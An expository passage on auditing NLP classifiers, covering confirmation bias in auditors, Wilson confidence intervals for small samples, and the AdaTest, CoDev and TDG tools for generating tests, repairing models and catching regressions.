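Auditors who have a hypothesis tend to look for examples that support it. Rastogi and colleagues saw this confirmation bias in their study of AdaTest++. One participant, interested in bias against Mormons, asked the suggestion model for sentences that showed such bias. If the sentiment classifier labels these sentences negative, the cause may be the word "Mormons" or the description of bias. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the participant also needed unbiased sentences about Mormons. Sentences about bias against Methodists would have helped too.

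The two participants who didn't save correct answers to arithmetic questions showed the same bias, so three of the six showed it in sessions of only thirty minutes.

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this habit in a classic 1960 experiment, described in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, and be told each time that the set fits. The six people who got the rule right on their first announcement had proposed about 1.8 sets that broke their own hypothesis for every set that fitted it, compared with about 0.2 for the others.

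Examples that fit a hypothesis can refute it when the true rule is narrower than the guess, as Jhaveri and colleagues note. An auditor who reads more club reviews may well find that the model gets most of them right, which would refute the hypothesis. But more club reviews can't show that the model makes the same mistake with restaurants and hotels. To find that, the auditor has to test the model on reviews that also praise the past but cover other businesses.

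Simple instructions can reduce the bias. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports an experiment in which telling people to search for evidence on both sides lowered the share who favoured their own view from 50% to 27.5%. Most existing auditing tools retrieve examples similar to those that support the user's hypothesis, so Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve examples that contradict it, but they didn't build or test such a tool.

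A suggestion model may not correct the auditor's bias. Jhaveri and colleagues gave number puzzles like Wason's to eleven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they too mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess. When prompted to consider opposites or alternatives, the models that reason before answering raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%. Newer models may need less prompting, but asking them for examples that would disprove the hypothesis takes little effort.

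*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 504 people tried to discover the rule in a number puzzle with different kinds of help. Of those who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those whose sequences were meant to disconfirm their guess and 5.9% of those who used a standard GPT chatbot. Number puzzles are very different from auditing, but the result favours drawing fresh, real examples at random from the subgroup before asking a model to write any.

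### How many examples are enough

Suppose a sentiment model is 94% accurate overall. An auditor collects ten new club reviews, and the model gets eight (80%) right. Ten reviews are too few to reliably estimate the model's accuracy on club reviews in general.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true accuracy. If someone drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For right-or-wrong data, the Wilson interval works well even with small samples:

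$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the accuracy on the sample, $n$ is the number of examples, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For eight right out of ten, the interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the model may do very badly on club reviews or just as well on them as on everything else. With 40 right out of 50, the accuracy is still 80%, but the interval runs from about 67% to 89%, which is well below 94%.

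| Fresh examples | Interval if 80% are right | Interval if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 85% to 93% |

Fifty examples are therefore enough to confirm a large gap. A gap of four points takes about 200, and even then only just.

The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives 55% to 105% for eight out of ten. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula usually makes error bars too narrow on small samples, and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. They also warn that related questions don't count as independent examples. Fifty variations on one club review, all from the same suggestion model, provide much less information than fifty reviews by different customers.

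The software that accompanies Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also warns against treating a judging model's scores as if they came from people, even when the two usually agree. If the judge scores one kind of answer lower than people would, that kind will look like a weakness of the target model. Having people label a random part of the sample, at least 15 items, makes it possible to estimate and correct the judge's bias.

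Fresh examples can be hard to get. If 1.5% of reviews are about clubs, an auditor needs about 3,300 new reviews to find 50. Finding 50 for the waterfront businesses, which had 11 reviews in a set of 38,000, would take more than 170,000. The auditor then has little choice but to write examples or have a model write them, and the measured accuracy will depend partly on how difficult the writer made them.

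The number of groups also matters. A model that is 94% accurate on everything has about a 12% chance of making two or more errors on any ten texts. Among 100 groups of ten, about 12 would score 80% or less by chance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) makes the same point about searches for weak subgroups in small samples. With groups of 50, the chance of scoring 80% or less falls below one in a thousand.

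*SubROC* (2025) searches for weak subgroups in one half of the data, tests only those subgroups on the other half, and corrects for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues don't make that correction, but suggest allowing for the number of tests when choosing the threshold. An auditor with three or four named clusters can skip elaborate corrections, but one who tests a hundred without correcting should expect several false alarms.

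### A short checking procedure

1. Write the name as a rule that a colleague could apply to a new text. Ask the colleague to name the cluster before seeing your version, and keep both names if they differ.
2. Decide how large a gap would be worth fixing.
3. Draw at least 50 fresh examples that fit the rule, at random and without looking at the model's answers. Leave out the texts that formed the cluster.
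4. Check the labels, then calculate the accuracy and its interval. If the interval includes the overall accuracy, collect more examples or set the name aside.
5. Change only the named feature in about twenty of the errors and see whether the model's answers change. Make a different edit of similar size as a control.
6. Test examples that lack the named feature but share the next most likely cause. If the model fails on those too, broaden or replace the name, and go back to step 3 with new examples.

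## Adding examples to a cluster

Once an auditor has confirmed that the target model is weak on a named subgroup, they collect more examples of that subgroup for training. Real examples can be scarce and writing them by hand is slow, so the tools use a suggestion model to draft them. The model can write more drafts than the auditor has time to read, so it matters which ones the tool shows first. AdaTest shows the drafts that the target model seems most likely to get wrong. CoDev, a later tool, shows those for which two models give different predictions.

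### AdaTest's testing loop

In AdaTest, a test is an input with an expectation about the output, for example that the classifier should not label "I am a racial minority" negative. Each test has a failure score, which rises as the target model gets closer to violating the expectation. Here it would be the model's confidence in "negative". Ribeiro and Lundberg describe the following loop:

1. The auditor opens a topic that contains a few tests. The target model may pass all of them.
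2. AdaTest puts about seven of the tests into a prompt as a plain list, with no instructions.
3. The suggestion model continues the list. AdaTest asks for one new item at a time, because items that a model writes in one go tend to converge on a single subject. It typically collects 25 to 150 candidates.
4. The target model processes all the candidates, and AdaTest sorts them by failure score.
5. The auditor reads the top few, keeps the valid ones and files them in the topic or a new subtopic.
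6. AdaTest builds the next prompt from the enlarged topic, favouring tests with high failure scores.

In one published run, an auditor was looking for negative comments that a sentiment classifier would label positive. They kept these four:

| Order | Test | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| First | "This is not good" | 0 |
| Second | "I didn't think the pizza was any good" | 0.28 |
| Third | "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" | 0.60 |
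| Fourth | "I didn't think the eggs were very good" | 0.94 |

The classifier handled the first sentence easily, so someone testing by hand might have moved on. The pizza sentence was a little harder. Once it was in the prompt, the suggestion model could generate similar sentences, some of them harder still. The suggestion model is not given the scores, so the increase in difficulty depends entirely on AdaTest's ranking and the auditor's choices.

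The run exposed a failure but didn't isolate its cause, because the last sentence both changed the food and added the word "very". Testing "I didn't think the eggs were good" would help separate the two changes.

If AdaTest always used the highest-scoring tests, one strong failure would appear in every prompt and the suggestions would all start to resemble it. To prevent this, AdaTest adds random noise to the scores, skips a test with 25% probability, and penalises tests whose embeddings are close to one already in the prompt. It puts the highest-scoring test last, because language models give more weight to the end of a prompt.

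Auditors may still find the suggestions hard to steer. Rastogi and colleagues point out that an auditor can't tell what the suggestion model treats as similar, so AdaTest++ also accepts requests in plain language. In their sentiment audits, participants saved an average of 27.6 failures each, of which 11.6 came from AdaTest's original method, 10.1 from the prompt templates and 5.6 from the participants' own writing. In the question-answering audits, the average was 19.6, of which only 5 came from the original method, 7.3 from the templates and 7.3 from the participants' own writing. Only three people did each task, but offering all three methods seems sensible.

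### CoDev's two models

AdaTest needs an expectation for every test before it can rank them. If all the tests in a topic have the same expected answer, this is easy. If the answers vary, the suggestion model has to write the expected answer as well as the input, and that answer may differ from what the auditor considers correct.

*Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) introduced CoDev to address this. The conference version, *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, renamed it CoAlign. A concept in CoDev is a subgroup together with the behaviour the auditor wants on it. For each concept, CoDev trains a small local model on the auditor's labels and compares its answers with the global model's.

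In a pilot study of CoDev, one user wanted a sentiment model to treat ordinary statements about Islam as neutral. The user's starting examples included "Alice practices Islam" (neutral) and "Lewis is a terrorist" (negative), and the global model already labelled them all correctly. CoDev then found sentences on which the global and local models disagreed. The global model wrongly labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative, and the local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral, which the user also considered wrong. The user's labels corrected the model that was wrong in each case.

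The local model can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that its mistakes differ from the global model's. It also needs few examples, since a simple rule is often accurate enough within a narrow subject. The full algorithm is:

1. The auditor supplies a few labelled examples of the concept. CoDev trains the local model on these alone, and the global model on the original data plus the examples of every concept so far.
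2. CoDev prompts GPT-3 with some of the concept's examples, favouring those on which the two models' predictions differ most.
3. It selects a batch of the new texts, again favouring large disagreements.
4. The auditor rejects texts that fall outside the concept and labels the rest.
5. After a set number of batches, CoDev updates both models.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until a round adds nothing new.

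CoDev fine-tunes its local and global models from their last saved state to keep the wait short. TDG (He et al.) uses the same method on error clusters and stops adding examples once the local model mostly agrees with the updated global model.

### A worked example with three features

Khani and Ribeiro illustrate the method with a model that predicts a number by multiplying each of three features by a weight and adding the results. The concept covers inputs whose first two features are equal. The auditor has labelled one of these inputs, $[1,1,0]$, with the value 2.

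The local model's weights therefore have to satisfy $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. Many sets of weights do, including $[2,0,0]$ and $[1,1,5]$. The example assumes that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is

$$w_{local} = [1, 1, 0]$$

The third weight is zero because nothing in the local model's data depends on the third feature.

The global model also has to fit the original data, which here consists of one input, $[0,1,1]$, with the value 2. This adds a second condition, $w_2 + w_3 = 2$. The smallest weights that satisfy both are

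$$w_{global} = \left[\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right]$$

Both models give the correct value for $[1,1,0]$, the auditor's only example, so testing them on it reveals no problem. But they disagree on $[0,0,1]$, where the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts 2/3. This input belongs to the concept because its first two features are zero, so CoDev prompts the auditor for the correct value.

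Suppose the auditor answers 0. The global model's third weight must then be zero, which makes its second weight 2 and its first weight 0:

$$w_{global} = [0, 2, 0]$$

After one label, the models agree on both $[1,1,0]$ and $[0,0,1]$. Every input in the concept is a combination of these two, so the models agree on the whole concept. They still disagree on $[1,0,0]$, but the local model's prediction there doesn't matter because that input is outside the concept.

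If the auditor had answered 1 instead, both models would have been wrong. Retraining would have given them both the weights $[1,1,1]$, so one label would again have been enough.

Khani and Ribeiro also prove an upper limit on the number of labels that linear models like these need. Once the local model is correct, the auditor only has to label examples that vary the input in ways the concept examples don't cover and the original data cover only in part. In the example, the only such variation is changing the third feature by itself. The third feature changes only together with the second in the original data, so the global model divided their combined effect between them.

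With real language models, one label may not settle a disagreement, and a suggestion model can't reliably write a sentence that differs from another in exactly one respect. The example still helps explain why two models can agree on all the auditor's examples and disagree on others.

### Starting from biased examples

An auditor's first few examples may have something in common that the auditor didn't intend. If all the club reviews they start with are complaints, for instance, the model may learn that mentioning a club makes a review negative.

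Khani and Ribeiro tested an extreme version of this on Amazon reviews containing "battery life" or "my skin". In the biased data, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. They started CoDev with ten of these reviews and added ten examples in each of five rounds. For comparison, they trained the same base model on an equal number of reviews drawn at random from the biased data.

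| | Accuracy on biased reviews | Accuracy on all battery and skin reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| Plain data collection | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

Plain data collection looked like the best method on the biased reviews but left the model slightly worse than before on the full set. With CoDev, the local model learned the bias and so disagreed with the base model on examples without it, which led GPT-3 to start writing such examples.

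In this experiment, a larger model with 98.6% accuracy stood in for the user and supplied all the labels. Khani and Ribeiro trained it on reviews of every kind of product in the Amazon dataset, but kept only those with one or five stars, so it had learned a clear-cut version of the task. Its labels also didn't vary with fatigue or second thoughts, as a person's might, so real auditors would probably do somewhat worse.

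The comparison also gave CoDev a large advantage. Plain data collection could draw only on the biased reviews, so it could never have produced a positive skin review, whereas GPT-3 could write one at any time. A fairer baseline would have used GPT-3's suggestions in random order, labelled by the same larger model. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 14-point difference came from looking for disagreements and how much from using GPT-3 at all.

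### Is disagreement the best way to choose?

Khani and Ribeiro also tested the selection method separately, without GPT-3. They compared three ways of selecting 50 examples per round from an existing pool: at random, by disagreement between the local and global models, and by uncertainty sampling, which picks the inputs on which the model is least confident.

The first test used a logical pattern called downward monotonicity, in which a statement about a group stays true when the group is made narrower. For example, if all cats like tuna, then all small cats like tuna. A model that was 93.5% accurate on its usual validation data got only 23.5% of pairs of statements like these right. It learned the pattern from fewer examples when CoDev chose them than with either of the other methods.

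They then had models learn several concepts at once. One model learned two logical patterns, and another learned to classify reviews from four product categories. The table gives accuracy after ten rounds, averaged over ten runs.

| Accuracy on | Random | Uncertainty | CoDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical patterns, average | 89.6% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Logical patterns, worse of the two | 87.7% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
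| Product reviews, average | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Product reviews, worst category | 85.3% | 85.9% | 86.0% |

CoDev came first in every row, but its lead over uncertainty sampling was never more than 0.3 points. Uncertainty sampling doesn't need a local model and is much simpler to build. These experiments didn't involve users either, and the labels presumably came with the datasets.

Disagreement should help most with confident mistakes, since uncertainty sampling would skip them. Clusters of errors may contain many of them, so CoDev's advantage could be larger there than in these pools, but nobody has run that comparison.

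Khani and Ribeiro also ran CoDev on six concepts that AdaTest's users had already worked on until new failures became hard to find. It quickly revealed about five more kinds of bug in each. For example, the model did not treat becoming blind and losing one's physical vision as the same thing. This is good evidence that bugs can remain even when new failures are hard to find, but weaker evidence that CoDev is the better tool, because CoDev started with all of AdaTest's examples and then had extra time. A fair comparison would give AdaTest's users the same extra time.

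### When the suggestion is wrong

Some suggested tests are invalid because their expected answer is wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg give the example of "I'm tired of being silenced", which AdaTest suggested as a sentence the classifier should not label negative. The classifier reasonably labelled it negative, so AdaTest recorded an apparent failure.

Sorting by failure score moves tests with wrong expected answers to the top of the list. Suppose that 10 of 100 suggested tests have the wrong expected answer, and that the target model is 95% accurate on all 100. It will fail about 4.5 of the 90 valid tests. It will also appear to fail about 9.5 of the 10 invalid ones, because its correct answers don't match the expected ones. About two thirds of the apparent failures would then be invalid, and this share increases as the target model becomes more accurate.

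An auditor who reads each test can discard the invalid ones, but fully automated testing has no such filter. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) generated requests for in-car assistants. Two experts checked 50 navigation requests and judged 93.5% valid on average, and the rate was 96% for requests to control the car. These rates are good, but they cover all generated requests, not just those that appeared to fail.

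Some of the published failures look doubtful. One request was to "turn the headlights", without "on" or "off", and the assistant left them off. The word may have been omitted deliberately, because some tests imitate speech-recognition errors, but the assistant could hardly be expected to guess it. Another request was to "drop the temperature 25 degrees". The assistant asked whether to set it to 25°C, which Sorokin and colleagues classify as an unnecessary question. A BMW expert considered all the failure types realistic, and they may well be, but reading the failing inputs would still have been worthwhile.

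### Drifting off topic

Each example the auditor keeps influences the next prompt, so small compromises can add up and move new examples far from the original cluster. An auditor working on "Suspicion v.s. Fact" might accept a pair about a feared strike, then one about a planned strike, then one about a cancelled strike. Each pair resembles the one before, but the last has nothing to do with suspicion.

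Suggestions can also become too narrow. Ribeiro and Lundberg show a sample prompt for a topic called "Negated positive", which should cover any sentence that negates something good. All seven tests in the prompt, and the suggestion that follows, are about disappointed expectations. One of them, "We were hopeful, but disappointed", contains no negation. A model trained on these might learn to handle disappointment and still misclassify "This is not good".

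The number of examples in the prompt affects both problems. According to Khani and Ribeiro, more examples keep the suggestions inside the concept, while fewer let the suggestion model explore. AdaTest's suggestions are also more accurate for narrow topics than for broad ones. Auditors can best protect themselves by comparing each suggestion with the cluster's written rule instead of with the last example they accepted.

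### When both models are wrong

CoDev looks for disagreements, so it can miss errors that both models make. In the three-feature example, if the original data had never involved the third feature, both models would have given it a weight of zero and predicted 0 for $[0,0,1]$. If the correct value was 1, both would have been wrong, but there would have been no disagreement for CoDev to find.

To reduce this risk, CoDev sometimes shows the auditor examples on which the models agree, but does so less often as the local model improves. Working on other concepts can also help, because a shortcut that works for one concept may cause visible errors in another.

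Neither measure estimates how many shared errors remain. Before stopping, the auditor could label a random sample of 50 suggestions on which the models agree. If the models are correct on all 50, the Wilson interval still allows an error rate of up to about 7%, so this check can rule out a large hidden problem but not a small one. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of text that the suggestion model writes.

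### Labels that nobody can settle

All four users in Khani and Ribeiro's pilot study eventually reached sentences they couldn't label. In the last rounds, the user working on Islam saw a sentence that might be neutral despite its grim subject, because it only reported something said by the "president of ISIS".

Khani and Ribeiro interpret this as a sign of success, because the models had learned the clear cases and only those near the boundary were left. That is plausible, and it gives the auditor a natural place to stop. But the study didn't measure the models' accuracy on fresh examples, so the users could also have run into hard cases before the easy ones were fixed. We can't tell which happened from the battery and skin experiment, because the larger model that replaced the user there always gave an answer.

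An auditor who can't decide on a label should leave the example out of the training data. A guess would teach the model a rule that the auditor doesn't hold. If two auditors are each sure of different labels, more examples won't settle the disagreement. CoDev can reveal such conflicts but has no way to resolve them, and it assumes that every input has one correct label.

### Variety and blind spots

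Finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues compared a search that looked only for failing inputs with one that also rewarded distance from the failures it had already found. They gave each method two hours and measured its coverage, meaning the share of failure clusters that it reached. On an open-source navigation assistant, averaged over three language models, the results were:

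| Method | Failing inputs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Search for failures only | 136 | 75% |
| Search for failures and variety | 91 | 86% |
| Random generation | 50 | 82% |

The search for variety found a third fewer failures but more kinds of failure. Random generation also did surprisingly well, and it had the highest coverage, 65%, on a separate set of safety questions. AdaTest protects less against repetition because it compares tests only with others in the same prompt, not with everything the auditor has already saved. Auditors could compensate by occasionally asking for examples unlike any in the topic.

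Asking a suggestion model for variety has limits, however, because its texts still tend to resemble one another. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts for translation tests and to vary the topic, length and style (*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*). In Bemba and Aymara, two languages with little training data, each model's texts were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even across topics. All three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts contained heavy repetition.

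Such habits can hide errors when the model suggesting examples is also the one being audited. Xu and colleagues found that each model ranked slightly higher on its own texts than on the others', by 0.09 to 0.24 places in a ranking of three, even though a separate program did the scoring. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that benchmarks can be biased towards the models that generate them, and attributes this to several causes. The effect is probably smaller in English, where the models write more varied text. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study audited a question-answering system with suggestions from the model that powered it, but an auditor today could easily use a different one.

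Asking the model to write the answers along with the inputs can also make the tests easier. When Xu and colleagues asked models for each text together with its translation, the models wrote texts they could translate better. Gemini's error score in Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73, though the change was small for the other two models. This is another reason to ask for inputs alone and let the auditor supply the labels.

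TDG can't improve the target model's performance on groups that the suggestion model doesn't represent, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If the suggestion model writes a dialect badly, the auditor will need real examples from people who speak it.

Other gaps are easy to close once someone notices them. *From What to How* (2026) describes a language model that wrote software tests for an order that could be confirmed, cancelled or pending. It wrote near-duplicate tests for the first two states and consistently missed the third. An auditor can avoid this by first listing the possible cases, then requesting tests for each.

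## Retraining the model and checking what else broke

Training the model on a batch of the auditor's labelled examples takes minutes or hours, but finding out how the training changed the model's other answers usually takes longer.

### Mixing new examples with old ones

Mixing original training data with the new examples guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of what it learned before. Ribeiro and Lundberg used equal amounts of each and continued training from the model's last saved state. This gives the new examples far more weight than retraining on all the original data would. In their QQP experiments, a repair had about 42 new examples, which made up half of the mix but would have been about 0.01% of the data if combined with all 364,000 original pairs.

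He and colleagues also used equal amounts of original and new data for SST. For MNLI, examples from different participants interfered with one another so much that the researchers switched to two parts original data and one part new. They don't say how they chose that ratio. An auditor who tries several ratios should compare them on data that isn't in the final test, or the chosen ratio will look better than it is.

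The choice of original examples for the mix may also matter. Khani and Ribeiro pick the original texts on which the first and current models' predictions differ most. The repair has changed the model's predictions most on these texts, so a small sample of them should protect its original behavior better than a random one, although Khani and Ribeiro didn't test this separately.

The new examples are useless as tests after training, because the model has been trained on their answers. This is a minor problem with AdaTest, since the auditor can quickly generate more. It is a bigger loss for someone who spent weeks writing a test suite by hand and then trained the model on it.

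### How a fix becomes a shortcut

Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, on tests that included neutral statements about immigration. One was "I am an undocumented new hire", which a sentiment classifier should not label negative. The repair took two rounds:

1. After the first round, the model handled the neutral statements correctly. But it now often answered "neutral" for strongly worded sentences about immigration too, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban" and "I am against all deportations", which should be negative.
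2. They added negative sentences like these with the correct label and trained again. The model then got both kinds right.

The first batch taught the model the wrong rule because its examples fitted "anything about immigration is neutral" as well as they fitted the intended rule. Additional neutral statements would also have fitted both rules. Only a sentence about immigration whose correct label was not neutral could distinguish the two.

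Including both labels from the start would probably have prevented this shortcut, but others are harder to foresee. One QQP topic includes "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" as duplicates. After training on such pairs, the model also labeled "more X" and "more [opposite of X]" as duplicates, such as "more patient" and "more irritable". It also matched "more British" with "less American". The test suite's designers had anticipated a different shortcut, based on the order of "more" and "less", and had included examples to block it. No topic in their suite covered the new mistakes exactly, so the auditor had to search again after retraining to find them.

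The same thing happened to a team at a large software company building a model to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes. The model missed tasks in the passive voice, such as "the experiment will be run next week". When one team member fixed this, the model started flagging "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task. Another round fixed that. After about three hours of these rounds, the model's F1 scores on two newly collected datasets had risen from 51.4 and 54.4 to 77.3 and 76.5. The team's earlier attempt, which used the same suggestion model without repeated testing, had reached 65.6 and 66.0. Only one person did this work, and they already knew about many of the model's problems. But the test data came from sources the team hadn't trained on, so the result is some of the most realistic evidence for the loop.

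### Topics fixed and topics broken

Ribeiro and Lundberg also ran a controlled comparison on QQP and on a version of SST with a neutral label. They tested the models with CheckList, a suite of tests built mostly from sentence templates with gaps for different words. A topic counted as failing if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. Before any repair, the models failed 22 of 53 QQP topics and 11 of 39 sentiment topics.

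For each task, they chose six failing topics and created repair data in two ways. The first took 50 examples from the topic's templates. The second started AdaTest with five examples and alternated between testing and retraining until new failures were hard to find. This took about three rounds per topic for QQP, producing 42 tests on average, and about four for sentiment, producing 56 on average.

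In the vast majority of cases, the AdaTest data fixed its target topics and several others without breaking any. The template data often pushed other topics over the 20% line. Using up to 500 template examples instead of 50 gave similar results, so the problem wasn't a shortage of data. Ribeiro and Lundberg also tried thousands of labelled examples from Polyjuice, a program that rewrites existing sentences. These fixed two QQP topics and broke one, while about 250 AdaTest examples fixed 11 and broke none.

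AdaTest's examples were more varied than the templates, which may explain part of the difference. But training on data from only the first AdaTest round also tended to cause failures on other topics, so the later rounds seem to matter too.

Counting topics can miss a lot of damage, because a topic whose failure rate rises from 2% to 19% still passes. The accuracy figures below, for models trained on all six topics, are a useful second check. PAWS contains question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and DynaSent contains difficult sentiment sentences from outside the movie reviews.

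| Accuracy on | Before repair | After template data | After AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP validation set | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment validation set | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The most striking result is on PAWS, where training on template data lowered the model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions by 11.5 points, while training on AdaTest data raised it by 9.4 points to 53.8%. That is still little better than random guessing, because there are only two possible answers.

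Ribeiro and Lundberg describe the effect on familiar data as negligible or not significant. The drop on sentiment was not significant, but the drop on QQP was. The QQP validation set has about 40,000 pairs, so a drop of 0.8 points means around 320 more wrong answers. Some of these may reflect QQP's inconsistent labels. Even so, a company whose users mostly ask ordinary questions could reasonably decide that the repair wasn't worth it.

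### What TDG's gains amount to

Zexue He and colleagues tested TDG on the half of the validation data they hadn't used for clustering. They trained the model separately on each participant's examples and once on everyone's combined. They compared TDG with two automatic methods, reweighting and paraphrasing. Reweighting gives more weight to the cluster the model does worst on, and paraphrasing rewords the cluster's existing examples until there are as many as TDG produced.

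| Training method | SST: weak clusters | SST: overall | MNLI: weak clusters | MNLI: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (target model) | 81.45% | 93.77% | 60.57% | 93.46% |
| TDG, pooled | 83.00% | 94.32% | 64.85% | 93.62% |
| TDG, one cluster at a time | 83.60% | not reported | 65.03% | not reported |
| Reweighting | 80.37% | 93.49% | 58.57% | 93.46% |
| Paraphrasing | 80.02% | 92.26% | 53.32% | 86.45% |

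The overall gains amount to very few texts. On SST, 0.55 points is about 2 of 436 sentences, and on MNLI, 0.16 points is about 8 of 4,908 pairs. Retraining fixes some answers and breaks others, so a small net gain can easily arise by chance. Suppose the new MNLI model fixed 40 pairs and broke 32. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the net result would typically vary by about $\sqrt{40+32}$, or 8.5 pairs, which is as large as the gain. He and colleagues averaged five runs but don't report how much the runs differed. The results support the claim that TDG improved weak clusters without noticeably harming overall accuracy, but they don't show that it made the model better overall.

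He and colleagues also write that pooled training improved every cluster, but their table shows improvement in only seven of the ten MNLI clusters. Accuracy on the second, fifth and ninth did not change. Some of the ten clusters were probably very small. Accuracy on the first rose from 51.85% to 59.26%, which is what 14 and then 16 right answers out of 27 would give.

Repairing some clusters can cancel the repair of another. The fifth cluster's accuracy rose from 55.56% to 66.67% when the model trained only on examples from that cluster, but was back at 55.56% when the model trained on examples from all the clusters. The first cluster improved only with the pooled data. He and colleagues suggest that clusters sometimes share a pattern and sometimes contradict each other. For example, "American" may go with one sentiment in sentences about technology and another in sentences about international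 relations.

The gains inside the clusters are also hard to reconcile with the overall gain. The ten clusters had an average of 88 pairs, so if they were all the same size, a 4.28-point improvement would mean about 38 more right answers. But the model gained only eight across the whole test half. Either the larger gains came mostly from the smaller clusters, or the model lost answers elsewhere. Counts of fixed and broken pairs would have shown which.

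Two further experiments on SST removed one part of TDG at a time:

- **Clusters without new examples.** The model trained on the existing sentences from the weak clusters. Average cluster accuracy fell from 81.45% to 80.45%, while overall accuracy rose slightly to 93.89%.
- **New examples without clusters.** GPT-3 wrote sentences similar to randomly chosen ones instead of those in the weak clusters. Cluster accuracy fell to 78.91% and overall accuracy to 93.17%.

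Both versions did worse than the original model on the weak clusters, so the combination seems to matter. But there were only two clusters, and the overall loss in the second experiment amounts to fewer than three sentences.

The drop in accuracy from paraphrasing is much too large to dismiss as noise. On MNLI, overall accuracy fell by seven points, or about 340 pairs, and accuracy on one weak cluster fell from 76% to 26%. Paraphrasing used the same number of training examples as TDG, but no person had checked the paraphrased ones.

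Reweighting can work better when people describe the weak group first, although accuracy elsewhere may fall further. In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 26 non-experts to describe in a few words where an image classifier went wrong, then retrained it to do well both on images that fitted the description and on the rest. On bird photos, accuracy on the worst group rose from 63.4% to 69.8%, but average accuracy dropped from 96.0% to 84.1%. On photos of faces, accuracy on the worst group rose from 31.1% to 83.7%, and average accuracy fell by about two points. These figures use the description from each participant that gave the best result, so a typical description would have helped less.

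### When one repair undoes another

Khani and Ribeiro, who designed CoDev, tested this kind of conflict on pairs of QQP concepts that Ribeiro and Lundberg had reported as fixed. In one pair, the first concept was that becoming "a positive person" means the same as becoming "a person who is not negative". The second was that adding a modifier changes a question's meaning, as "accredited" does in "an accredited photographer". A model that learns the second concept too broadly might treat any extra words as a change of meaning, and so get the first wrong.

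For each tool, they trained one model on the first concept's data and another on the data for both concepts. They then generated new question pairs for the first concept and labelled 50 on which the two models disagreed. With AdaTest's data, adding the second concept broke 24 of the 50 and fixed 2. With CoDev's data, it broke 7 and fixed 5. For another pair of concepts, where the second was more compatible with the first, adding the second broke 18 and fixed 18 with AdaTest's data, and broke 9 and fixed 20 with CoDev's.

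The difference between 24 and 7 somewhat overstates CoDev's advantage. Khani and Ribeiro set aside question pairs that were invalid, off topic or unclear, which left 26 usable disagreements for AdaTest and 12 for CoDev. The second concept broke 92% of AdaTest's and 58% of CoDev's. CoDev also started with AdaTest's examples and added more.

The test's second limit is that it measures only what happened within 50 disagreements, not how common disagreements were. If AdaTest's two models disagreed on 1% of all question pairs and CoDev's on 5%, CoDev's data could have broken more answers in total. The opposite could just as well be true.

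To catch such conflicts, CoDev rechecks every earlier concept whenever someone adds a new one. It keeps the small local model for each concept, generates more examples, and asks the auditor for labels only where the updated global model newly disagrees with a local one. This is similar to regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. Fixing an old concept can in turn interfere with the new one, so the auditor may have to go back and forth. For simple linear models, Khani and Ribeiro prove an upper limit on how often this can happen.

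### When to stop

AdaTest, TDG and CoDev each have a different stopping rule:

| Tool | The auditor stops when |
|---|---|
| AdaTest | finding new failures becomes "qualitatively difficult" |
| TDG | the local and global models mostly agree |
| CoDev | a full round adds no new examples |

All three rules depend on what the current search can find. A search can stop turning up bugs while many remain: CoDev found about five more kinds of bug in each of six concepts that AdaTest had finished. Some of these bugs came from shortcuts. The model labeled "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as duplicates, apparently because it had learned to match a quality with its negated form without checking which quality was being negated. It also treated "Is he an artist?" and "Is he an artist among other people?" as different questions, as if any added phrase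 changed the meaning. Other bugs came from learning a rule too narrowly. The model failed to distinguish "a famous court case" from "a famous American court case", even though the concept was about this kind of modifier.

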